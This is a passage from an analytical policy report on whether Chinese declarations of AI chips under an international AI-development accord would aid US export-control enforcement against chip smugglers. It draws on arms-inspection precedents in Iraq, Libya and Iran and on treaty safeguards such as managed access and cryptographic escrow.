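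Foreign governments have cooperated, but only against conduct that their own laws forbid. In February 2025 Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers whose supposed end user was a shell company named Luxuriate Your Life. In the Megaspeed case, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that police had investigated Alice Huang and found no basis to prosecute. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is still looking into whether the company broke Singaporean law. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore, and a better American list of suspects would not change that.

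American officials can do very little inside China. In a letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, members of Congress wrote that visits to check chipmaking machines need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take months to arrange and are escorted by security personnel.

### Convicting a smuggler and blocking one

Legal authority limits some uses of the information and hardly matters for others. Prosecution is the most demanding use, because the government has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular person knowingly broke the rules. A declared serial number can prove that a chip is in China, but the first buyer will say that it resold the server in good faith. The stickers and the false statements to an inspector are much better evidence of intent, and investigators found them outside China.

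A prosecutor who used the declaration in court would also have to show it to the defense, whose lawyers would object that they could not cross-examine the Chinese officials who compiled it. Investigators would probably treat it as a lead and look for other evidence. The declaration might also come too late. The general time limit for charging federal crimes is five years, so a declaration made in 2029 would be of little use against someone whose only sale was in 2023.

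BIS can block a supplier on much weaker evidence. It listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not assert that any diversion had happened. Megaspeed now needs a license for everything covered by American export rules, and BIS will presume denial. A pattern in a declaration, such as thousands of chips in China that were all first shipped to one Malaysian company, would easily meet that standard. Nvidia needs even less evidence to stop selling to a customer, as it did with Megaspeed.

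If officials shut down a smuggling company, the smugglers can set up another. How much that matters depends on how long they take and how quickly Washington acts. Suppose a smuggling route runs until officials notice it and act, and the smugglers then need four months to build a new one. Their smuggling stops only for those four months.

| Months to notice | Months to act | Months to rebuild | Share of time closed |
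|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 4 | 10% |
| 0 | 24 | 4 | 14% |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 18% |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 40% |

The first row roughly follows the Megaspeed timeline, assuming the suspicions are correct and ignoring Nvidia's earlier decision to stop selling. Perfect information alone (the second row) barely helps, and faster action alone helps a little more. Together they close the route for four times as long as at present, so a declaration would be most useful to a government that already acts quickly.

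Four months may be a realistic time to replace a shell company. A cloud provider that can plausibly order billions of dollars of chips needs premises, staff, bank credit and a relationship with Nvidia, and might take a year to replace. If rebuilding takes 12 months, the first row becomes 25% and the last becomes 67%. Blocking a few bulk buyers would therefore do more than chasing many small ones, and BIS can find bulk buyers with a fairly small sample of serial numbers.

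### Transit countries and new rules

Washington can put pressure on a transit country without proof against any one company, because it can restrict its own exports as it likes. It did so for five countries in last month's remote-access rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or further license rules. If a declaration let officials trace chips to their first buyers, they would know which countries to single out. They now rely largely on the cases they happen to have caught.

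Such pressure has had some effect. On November 12, as Washington was preparing the rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to the Korean news report *US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centers* (Park, 2026). In the same report, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, says he expects the American controls to reduce demand for AI computing across the region. Governments that want data centers have a reason to do only as much as Washington insists on. American officials could press a partner government more effectively if they could show it the evidence, but an accord with China might not allow them to share it.

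Writing rules requires the least evidence, because BIS does not have to show that anyone has done anything wrong. The H20 is the clearest example. China lawfully imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the license requirement of April 2025. Nvidia told investors at the time that the government had based the requirement on the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

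The United States could learn from Nvidia how many H20s China had, but it knew much less about where they were and how many were running together. It needed those facts to judge whether the chips were being used in supercomputers, and a list of sites with the chip models at each would have provided them. If China had declared its lawful chips more openly, however, it might have lost the right to buy more of them sooner.

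The H20 restriction also shows that a rule based on good information can work badly. Epoch AI thinks the restriction increased the incentive to smuggle, and the $1 billion of chips traced by the Financial Times entered China while it was in force.

### Declared training abroad

A use declaration could most easily lead to a new rule on Chinese firms' use of rented chips, which American rules mostly allowed until last month. The House committee's April 2026 report cites press accounts that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those B200s equal 90,000 H100s, almost 120 times the threshold BIS has since adopted.

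The committee wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would let BIS control cloud access the way it controls exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It has not become law, and if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The November rule does part of the same job through BIS's existing power over hardware, by controlling the sale of chips to data centers that serve Chinese firms. BIS has less power over a data center that already has its chips. Morrison Foerster notes that operators who keep serving such customers without a license after the 90-day period will "face future export restrictions", a penalty that applies to later shipments. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including by cloud companies in the United States, which can serve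 a Chinese customer without exporting anything.

Washington wrote this rule without any declaration, after years in which the practice was, in Cantwell's words, a "well-known loophole". Information was clearly not what had been missing. But declared training runs could affect how BIS applies the rule and what it does next:

- A declared run at a named site in Malaysia would let BIS notify that site's suppliers. They could no longer say they didn't know who the customer was, and the license requirement would apply to their next sale.
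- If Chinese developers declared large runs in a country outside the five, BIS would have grounds to add a sixth.
- The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. If ByteDance declared a language-model training run at a site that had claimed this exemption, BIS would probably narrow it.

None of these steps would require evidence that meets a court's standards, so Beijing might reasonably worry about use declarations, even though they contain little information about smuggling.

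### Knowing and loosening anyway

Washington has also relaxed its controls while knowing about the smuggling, so a better count of the chips China already has will not stop an administration that wants to sell it more. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, a month after BIS had inspected Megaspeed, and opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, when the Supermicro investigation was already well advanced. In a December 3 letter requesting a hearing with Lutnick, Cantwell complained that China gets American chips through authorized sales as well as smuggling (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026)).

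Loosening export controls may reduce smuggling. Epoch AI reports that gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restriction, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports. If Chinese firms are buying fewer American chips because their government tells them to, BIS has less to stop. But a company that can't get Beijing's permission to import an H200 may buy a smuggled one from a dealer, since that trade is legal inside China. Declarations by chip model over a few years would show which effect was larger.

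### When evidence of smuggling argues against the controls

Proof of smuggling could also make Washington less willing to stop it. Suppose China's declaration implied that it held 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, the top of Epoch AI's range and more than half of China's computing power. Members of Congress who favor controls would call for more agents and heavier penalties. Nvidia and its allies could answer that four years of restrictions had mainly enriched smugglers, and that the United States might as well sell the chips itself.

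The government also has a financial reason to stop smuggling, because it collects a 25% tariff on licensed H200s and nothing on smuggled ones. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, 100,000 licensed H200s would bring in $750 million, over three times what Congress gives BIS in a year.

If Beijing also thought disclosure would discredit the controls, it might want to declare its smuggled chips, or even exaggerate their number, and accept losing some suppliers. This would be a gamble, because the House committee concluded from the growing number of violations that China was increasingly desperate for restricted technology and that the United States needed to punish smuggling more severely. A larger number might only make the committee more certain of both conclusions.

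The size of the smuggled stock is a poor measure of whether the controls work. Their effect depends on how many chips China would have had without them, which no declaration can show. Prices are a better indication. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company paying double gets half as many chips for its money, so the controls can hold China back even when smuggling is common. If the premium disappeared, smugglers might be getting chips through easily, or Chinese firms might no longer want them. Declaring purchase prices along with the dates would help to distinguish the two, but none of the basic proposals include prices, and buyers have strong reasons to keep them private.

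## Did earlier arms inspections help enforce export controls?

No country has declared its AI chips to a rival, but Iraq, Libya and Iran all told international inspectors where they had bought weapons technology, and some of the sellers had broken export laws. The inspectors learned a great deal about these suppliers, but governments were slower to act on the information and often kept the suppliers' names secret.

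### How inspectors traced Iraq's suppliers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The Council made relief from a trade embargo conditional on compliance, so Iraq's disclosures were coerced. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear program, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for the rest.

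*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks that Iraq used to buy its technology. About 95% of the ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons came from abroad. When Western governments began to control such exports in the 1980s, Iraq ran short of some chemicals and failed to buy large fermenters for its biological program. It then moved most of its buying to countries without controls and used brokers, false end-user certificates and several transshipments per order, all of which raised its costs.

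Because Iraq had imported so much, inspectors could check its declarations against what foreign suppliers had sold it. They asked the suppliers' governments for records and questioned the companies. Inside Iraq, they copied serial numbers and shipping marks, followed the codes on bank accounts, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers.

This produced several breakthroughs. One foreign supplier gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of the missiles it had sold, which inspectors needed to work out whether any were missing. Other suppliers' records led inspectors to dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Inspectors also traced the packaging of some growth medium, used to grow bacteria, to its seller, who told them how much Iraq had bought. They used the figures to press Iraq until it admitted in 1995 to parts of a biological weapons program.

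Iraq knew that inspectors had spoken to some of its suppliers, but not which ones or what they had said. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq therefore often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. Chinese officials drawing up a list of chips would be just as unsure what American intelligence already knew, and that might make them more honest.

Much of this information went from the exporting countries to the inspectors. Sales records helped verify Iraq's disarmament, but cases in which the inspections helped enforce an export law are harder to find.

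### What governments did with the names

UNSCOM did not publish the suppliers' names. In 1991 its head, Rolf Ekeus, said that the Security Council would get a classified list and that a government could ask for details only about itself and its own companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Nuclear Suppliers May Never Be Named*. He wanted the suppliers to keep talking, as the newspaper's *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* later explained. UNMOVIC recalls that governments handed over their most sensitive information only once they had seen that the inspectors could keep it secret.

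The names did reach governments that could prosecute. In March 1996 the British government told Parliament that UNSCOM had given it, in confidence, the names of British companies that might have supplied items found at Iraqi weapons sites. The government refused to publish the names because doing so could harm innocent companies, but it promised to investigate any evidence of wrongdoing (Hansard, 1996). Western governments also had their own reputations to protect. When Iraq's 2002 declaration again named Western companies, The Irish Times' *Dossier on Iraqi arms names Western suppliers* noted that Western states had earlier fought the publication of such names.

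Iraq's disclosures about its weapons programs may have led Germany to reopen an export case. In 1993 a German court convicted Karl Heinz Schaab, a centrifuge specialist, of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors to Iraq, but treated it as a minor offense. After Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq decided to reveal much more, including how far Schaab had helped it. Germany reopened its investigation late that year after receiving new information. The timing suggests that the information came from Iraq's disclosures, but *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, does not give the source.

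Schaab fled to Brazil, then returned and pleaded guilty to treason for selling Iraq classified centrifuge documents. The court sentenced him to five years but counted each month he had spent in a Brazilian jail as three, so he went free after paying 80,000 marks in fines and fees. Two of his colleagues never faced trial because they had died before Kamel defected. Even with a detailed disclosure and a willing prosecutor, the case took more than three years.

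### Watching Iraq's imports

In 1996 the UN Security Council set up a system to monitor what Iraq would buy once the embargo ended. One speaker in the Council's debate argued that the system would also benefit Iraq, because other countries would be more willing to trade with a buyer under supervision. Baker and colleagues make much the same argument for verified chip exports.

The UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995) describes how the system was to work:

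1. Before a listed item was shipped, Iraq and the supplier's government each notified a joint UNSCOM–IAEA office in New York. They named the supplier, the item and the end user.
2. The office gave the transaction a number, so that it could match the two notices.
3. Inspectors could tag the equipment when it arrived and check later that it was still where it should be.
4. If they found a listed item that nobody had reported, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose.

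The office did not issue licenses, and governments could add stricter controls of their own. But if Iraq seemed to be importing more of something than it could legitimately use, the office could ask Iraq to stop and then advise every country not to agree to new sales. Inspection data did not lead so directly to a restriction on exports in any of the other cases here. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (Resolution 1051, 1996) limited access to the notices to UNSCOM and the IAEA.

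UNMOVIC found no sign that Iraq had used its declared imports from 1996 to 1998 for banned weapons. Inspectors did find several listed items that had never gone through the declaration system. Iraq said its factories had bought them from private traders on the "local market". A Chinese company found with H100s could likewise say, perhaps truthfully, that it had bought them from a dealer in Shenzhen.

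After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notices, but Iraq stopped sending them. Over the next four years, Iraq rebuilt its buying network and imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of trading companies. UNMOVIC concluded that export licenses based only on end-user certificates could not prevent transshipment, and that someone had to check the goods on site.

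### Spying through the inspectors

UNSCOM depended on governments, especially the US government, for inspectors, equipment and intelligence. By the mid-1990s it was intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons programs. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

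The spying did not by itself end the inspections. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors withdrew that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. But Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports made it much harder for any government to argue for the commission's return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq did not let them in until November 2002.

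This was the danger that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes. The confidentiality rule in Resolution 1051 did not protect against it, because the rule covered import notices but not the equipment that inspectors brought with them. An accord that protected only China's list of chips would have the same gap if foreign inspectors could install devices in Chinese data centers.

### Libya, Iran and the Khan network

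Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a private network that sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya. Both countries described their purchases to the IAEA in 2003.

Iran did so under pressure. An opposition group had exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in September 2003 the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its program. Iran admitted that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. It did not disclose drawings for a more advanced centrifuge, which inspectors learned about a few months later.

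Inspectors also found evidence on the equipment itself. Iranian centrifuge parts carried traces of highly enriched uranium, and Iran said the parts had arrived contaminated. In 2005 the IAEA compared the traces with samples from Pakistani parts, and the results largely supported Iran's account. A used chip carries no such traces of its earlier owners, so an investigator would need its serial number and sales records to identify them.

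Libya's disclosure was closer to voluntary. The country had been talking secretly with the United States and Britain, and in December 2003 it announced it would give up its weapons programs. Two months earlier, Italy had seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. The Arms Control Association reported that another container of parts on the same ship had gone unnoticed.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the results of almost five years of checking. Libya told the agency in detail what it had paid the network. It had received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of an advanced model. The know-how came from one source, and middlemen arranged for companies elsewhere to make the equipment. The report lists 13 countries where these companies operated, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.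 It names Khan but generally identifies other suppliers only by nationality, for example as "a Belgian entity" or "a Japanese company".

Even with Libya's cooperation, the IAEA could not confirm everything. It called Libya's account of acquiring the centrifuges "not inconsistent" with the agency's findings. The IAEA uses that phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. Inspectors could probably say no more than that about a Chinese declaration of purchase dates and suppliers.

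More enforcement followed than in Iraq's case. In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies, named in the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009). By then, many of Khan's associates were in custody, on trial or convicted. The department credited eight governments, including Malaysia, Turkey and Pakistan, with helping to shut the network down. The U.S. sanctions came five years after Libya's announcement, when the department already believed the network had stopped operating.

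The trials also showed the limits of the evidence. Gerhard Wisser, who had helped to build a centrifuge plant in South Africa for Libya, pleaded guilty there and received a suspended 18-year sentence. The German government could not show that Gotthard Lerch, who had supplied piping technology for the plant, was knowingly involved in Libya's weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association. Prosecutors of chip smugglers would have the same difficulty proving what a supplier knew.

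It is hard to say how much of this enforcement Libya's disclosure made possible. American and British intelligence had been following the network for years and tipped off the Italians about the ship. But intelligence agencies seldom let prosecutors use their sources in court, while Libya provided payment records, shipping documents and the machines, which the United States shipped home.

### A licensed channel for Iran's imports

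The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, tried to make some of Iran's purchases visible. It created a procurement channel through which Iran could legally import nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that could also help make a weapon.

To export to Iran, a company applied through its own government, which sent a proposal to the UN Security Council. EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the deal that set up the channel, required the names and addresses of the exporter and the importer, what the item was for and where Iran would use it. A working group of the six powers and Iran had up to 30 working days to consider the proposal, and one objection was usually enough to block it. The Security Council made the final decision. Iran also had to let the exporting country check how it used the dual-use goods, whereas BIS has no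 comparable right for H200s in China.

The members shared the data, so until the United States left the deal in May 2018, American, Chinese and Russian officials all saw who in Iran was buying what. EEAS's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group and the Joint Commission* obliged members to prevent unauthorized disclosure and not to take commercial advantage of the data, but it did not forbid them to use the data to enforce their own export laws. Iran could accept this because it wanted approval for the purchases it was disclosing and had no reason to name a smuggler in a proposal.

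Few companies used the channel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 proposals by about mid-2017, two-thirds of them from Germany, for goods such as machine tools and carbon fiber. Albright and Stricker's (2018) *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update* found no proposals from China, which had long been a route for Iran's illicit buying. Frazier's (2024) *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* put the total at only 52 by December 2024, or fewer than six a year. The Security Council approved 37 of them, and the average proposal took 50 days.

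Low demand partly explains this, because many banks refused Iranian business for fear of American sanctions. But some trade bypassed the channel. The United Arab Emirates seized four shipments in 2016 and 2017 that should have gone through it, according to the Washington Institute. The channel helped enforcement somewhat in such cases, because sending any listed item to Iran without approval broke a Security Council resolution, whatever the buyer meant to do with it.

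In the six months to May 2025, the working group met five times and had no proposals to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). In late August, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of violating the deal and triggered a clause that restored the old UN sanctions 30 days later, on September 28. No other country could block the move, according to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Russia and China rejected it as illegal, according to Forecast International's *Iran Turned to Russia, China for Missiles After 12-Day War* (2026). The return of sanctions made little difference to the channel, because the resolution that set it up was due to expire in October anyway.

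Such a channel would work better for licensed H200s than for smuggled H100s. It would make lawful trade easier to see, but it would help against smuggling only if buyers preferred the lawful route or someone searched the cargo.

### Managed access and the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is voluntary, and most of its inspections take place at ordinary chemical companies. Its negotiators therefore had to protect commercial and military secrets that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

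In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere in a country at short notice. The United States and other governments came to worry about what foreign inspectors might see. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s and found that it could usually satisfy inspectors without showing them everything. This work led to managed access, in which the two sides negotiate limits on an inspection on the spot. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms in a building, which the inspectors choose. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

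Managed access mainly serves the treaty's challenge inspections, which a member can request when it accuses another of cheating. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access has been rehearsed many times but never tested in a real dispute between rivals.

Members also declare their chemical plants and their trade in certain chemicals. They report trade as totals for each country, without naming sellers. The treaty's secretariat grades the data by secrecy, but other members routinely receive the declarations. A member may use confidential data only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. That rule would reassure Beijing more than the Iranian one. But the chemical treaty requires members to restrict some exports, so they can use the data for that purpose. An AI accord that did not mention American chip controls would give Washington no such justification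 for using declarations to enforce them.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members tried and failed to negotiate a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. Daley lists disputes over export controls among the reasons for the failure, along with commercial secrets and biodefense.

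The dispute concerned the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western countries coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. Iran, China and several developing countries argued that a state which accepted verification should not also face these controls. Western governments refused to give up the controls, and the United States worried that the protocol would weaken them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would put American biodefense and business secrets at risk and do little to catch cheats.

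Export controls were probably not the decisive issue, since the United States had enough other objections to reject the text. But Beijing complained then that verification would not bring freer trade, and it could easily say the same about chips. In that case, a promise to keep its declaration away from BIS would not be enough, and Beijing might also want BIS to lift some of the controls.

### Where the comparison with China fails

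Iraq had lost a war and was under embargo when it disclosed its suppliers, and Libya wanted to escape sanctions. Nobody can put China in either position. China has a veto in the Security Council, so it would declare its chips only on terms it had accepted.

Iraq and Libya had also bought things that the Security Council or their own treaty commitments forbade them to have or to hide. Inspectors needed to know where the equipment had come from in order to find the rest of it. Owning an H100 chip doesn't violate any treaty, and an accord that limited large training runs would not make it illegal. China could reasonably refuse to disclose a chip's history, except where inspectors needed it to find undeclared chips.

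Chip smugglers break American law, whereas Germany and South Africa prosecuted nuclear suppliers under their own laws. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to have laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear weapons. No comparable resolution covers AI chips. UNSCOM could give Britain the names of British companies and leave any prosecutions to British courts, but a list of Malaysian chip dealers would be most useful to the United States, which would also be a party to the accord.

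China also still needs its suppliers. The Iraqi centrifuge expert who told inspectors about Schaab said he had thought the German was already in jail. Until then, he and his colleagues had been determined to protect the Germans who had helped them, even though their program had ended. Chinese companies are still buying chips, and a dealer named in a declaration this year might be one they hope to buy from next year.

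## Which treaty terms could limit what Washington learns or does?

If Chinese companies still buy from a dealer on the list, Beijing will want terms that protect the dealer. An accord could require less detail, or it could require the detail and restrict what American officials do with it. Leaving details out protects China even if Washington breaks its word, but it usually makes cheating easier. Restricting their use doesn't weaken verification, but Beijing has to trust Washington to comply.

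### Asking for less detail

China could declare its national total as a broad band, such as 1.5 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, instead of an exact figure such as 2.0 million. Subtracting the 1.364 million that ChinaTalk attributes to lawful purchases and Chinese factories would leave a smuggled stock of between 136,000 and 1.1 million, even before allowing for errors in ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch AI already puts the smuggled stock between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so Washington would learn little except that the highest estimates were probably wrong.

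If China declared only a band for its total computing power, Beijing would not have to trust anyone with a more precise figure. But if it declared a band every year, its total would be fairly clear in the year it moved from one band to the next. Bands would also make verification much harder. China's total could differ by as much as ten clusters of 100,000 H100s within a band a million H100-equivalents wide, and each of those clusters could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

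An accord could also require countries to declare each site's computing power without naming the chips. Because the export rules that have applied to a chip depend on its model, this would hide most of what a count by model would reveal. It would hide little at large sites, where analysts can estimate the electricity supply from satellite images. At Horinger, the same electricity would support twice as much computing on Nvidia chips as on Huawei's, so analysts could infer the brand from the declared figure. At small sites, they usually have no electricity estimate to compare with that figure.

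Inspections would be somewhat less accurate because inspectors could not check how China converted its chips into H100-equivalents. If China used DeepSeek's low rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C instead of the chip's specifications, a site with 40,000 of these chips could declare 24,000 H100-equivalents and leave almost 7,000 undeclared.

An exemption for small sites would protect smugglers better, since dealers described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. The size of the exemption the accord could allow depends on its limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and exempt clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. If the limit were 10²⁶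 operations, the same reasoning would allow an exemption of 1,600 H100-equivalents, enough to cover most of the orders that dealers described.

But a state could link its exempt sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might carry out a large training run together, and says a cheating state would probably try this. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that such training will lose almost no efficiency, and conclude that an accord on AI development must cover small data centers as well as large ones. If they are right, 63 exempt sites of 1,600 H100s each could do the work of a 100,000-chip cluster.

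As algorithms improve, the exemption would also have to shrink to hold AI capability constant. The MIRI draft cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an exemption of 1,600 would have to drop to about 60 within three years. The draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, partly for that reason. Beijing could trust an exemption at the start because the data would never leave China, but it would have to expect later demands for a lower threshold.

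### What inspectors see and whom they tell

Managed access, which chemical weapons inspectors have long rehearsed, would let a data center's operator cover the labels while inspectors counted the machines. The inspectors would have to make sure that machines they had already counted weren't moved to the next site and counted again. They could do that by attaching their own tags, which would identify each machine without recording who had sold it. An experienced inspector might still recognize an Nvidia server by its shape. If the operator covered the whole machine, the inspector could no longer be sure that it contained AI chips.

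China could trust this arrangement more than most, because its officials would be present and could see what the inspectors saw. Several terms in the MIRI draft would also limit what Washington learns. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection, and those inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the agreement. A challenge inspection would also need the consent of every member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, so Beijing could veto an inspection of its own sites.

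A neutral secretariat could hold the full list of declared chips, send its own inspectors and tell each government only whether the other was complying. With Nvidia's sales records, the secretariat could search for missing chips as thoroughly as BIS could. Washington would have to accept its finding without seeing the serial numbers or other evidence.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. The stated reason is that both governments will insist on reaching their own conclusions. That is probably true of Washington, whose officials would be staking national security on those conclusions. But under this rule, the technical body would not protect China's suppliers.

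Beijing would also doubt that a secretariat could keep secrets, given what happened at UNSCOM. Splitting control of the data might help. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification systems that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Similarly, the secretariat could be allowed to release a site's details from the list only after an agreed panel found signs of a breach there. China would then risk exposing its suppliers mainly where it appeared to have cheated. Negotiators would have to agree on the panel's members, and Washington would worry that a divided panel would never release anything.

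### Sealing the list

Cryptography offers a way to hand over a complete list without letting the other side read it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a full inventory of the country's nuclear sites, which North Korea could not safely give because the inventory would also have been a list of targets. For AI chips, the scheme would work like this:

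1. China writes an entry for each batch of chips and adds a long random number to it.
2. It puts each entry through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string. In practice, nobody can recover the text from the string or find another text that produces the same one.
3. It combines the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one string is left. It gives Washington only that last string.
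4. To open an entry later, China reveals its text and random number, along with the neighboring strings on the way to the top (ten of them for a list of 1,000). Washington repeats the hashing and checks that it gets the same final string.

In what is called a commitment, China would give American officials a string of characters computed from its list before showing anyone the list itself. If China later altered an entry, the recomputed string would not match, so China could not adjust the list to fit what Washington turned out to know. If the talks collapsed before China revealed the list, American officials would have only the string.

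The random numbers are essential when declaring chips, because Nvidia knows every serial number it has issued. Without the random numbers, Washington could hash all the serial numbers and look for matches among the strings China had revealed.

Inspectors would choose entries at random for China to open, then visit the sites, because an opened entry shows only what China wrote. Suppose 5% of 1,000 entries are false. The chance that 60 openings include at least one of them is

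1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%,

and 94% of the list stays sealed. Rarer falsehoods require more openings:

| Share of the 1,000 entries that are false | Openings for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the list exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 3% |
| 5% | about 60 | 6% |
| 2% | about 140 | 14% |
| 1% | about 260 | 26% |

A longer list would be easier to protect. If 5% of 100,000 entries were false, opening 60 entries would still give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, but it would expose only 0.06% of the list.

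Even a few openings could reveal a large supplier of smuggled chips. If a third of the entries concern smuggled chips, 60 openings would include about 20 such entries. A company that had supplied one in ten of the smuggled batches would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of appearing among those 20. To prevent this, China could seal each entry's details in layers, as Philippe and colleagues propose for weapons sites. It would reveal the location and the amount of computing power first, and the serial numbers only if inspectors found a discrepancy.

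Opening randomly chosen entries can expose false ones but not omissions. Even if inspectors opened every entry, they wouldn't find a chip that had been left off the list. This is a serious weakness, because China would find it safest to leave smuggled chips off.

Philippe and colleagues offer a partial answer: divide a map of North Korea and its surroundings into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and give each point its own entry in the sealed list. Most entries would record that nothing is there. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether the site was on the list without revealing any other entry. If the site was not listed, a special inspection would follow.

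A grid with the same spacing would need about 3.6 million points to cover China, which a computer could handle easily. The method would work for large data centers, but Washington can ask only about places it already suspects, and it seldom has reason to suspect a rented room with 300 chips. Beijing would also learn from each question where American intelligence was looking.

Washington could ask about serial numbers in the same way. For example, it could pick 1,000 chips from the Supermicro case that it believed were in China and ask whether their serial numbers were on the list. If they were, the declaration would be more credible, but prosecutors would also have confirmation that the chips had reached China. The best test for omissions would therefore produce the evidence that Beijing wanted to withhold. A neutral secretariat could reveal less by checking all 1,000 privately and reporting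 only how many it found.

More advanced cryptography could reduce the need to open entries. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Each time a country moved or dismantled a warhead, it would update its sealed record and prove that the change obeyed the treaty. A country could similarly prove that its sealed chip entries added up to less than an agreed total. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so it stays secure if either one does. An American–Chinese version could use China's standard hash function, SM3. The system's developers demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

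The warhead system relies on inventories that the United States and Russia already keep for themselves and have strong reasons to keep accurate, because a misplaced warhead is dangerous. China is not known to keep a similar inventory of AI chips, and a company that bought smuggled hardware may hide it from its own government. A zero-knowledge proof would show that China had added up its records correctly, but not that the records were true.

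### A promise not to use the data

Washington could agree not to use China's declaration to enforce American export law. American analysts could still see the whole list, so this term would not weaken verification. But Beijing would find it hard to tell whether Washington was keeping its promise. If BIS blacklisted a Malaysian dealer a year later, Chinese officials would not know whether the name came from the declaration or from an informant.

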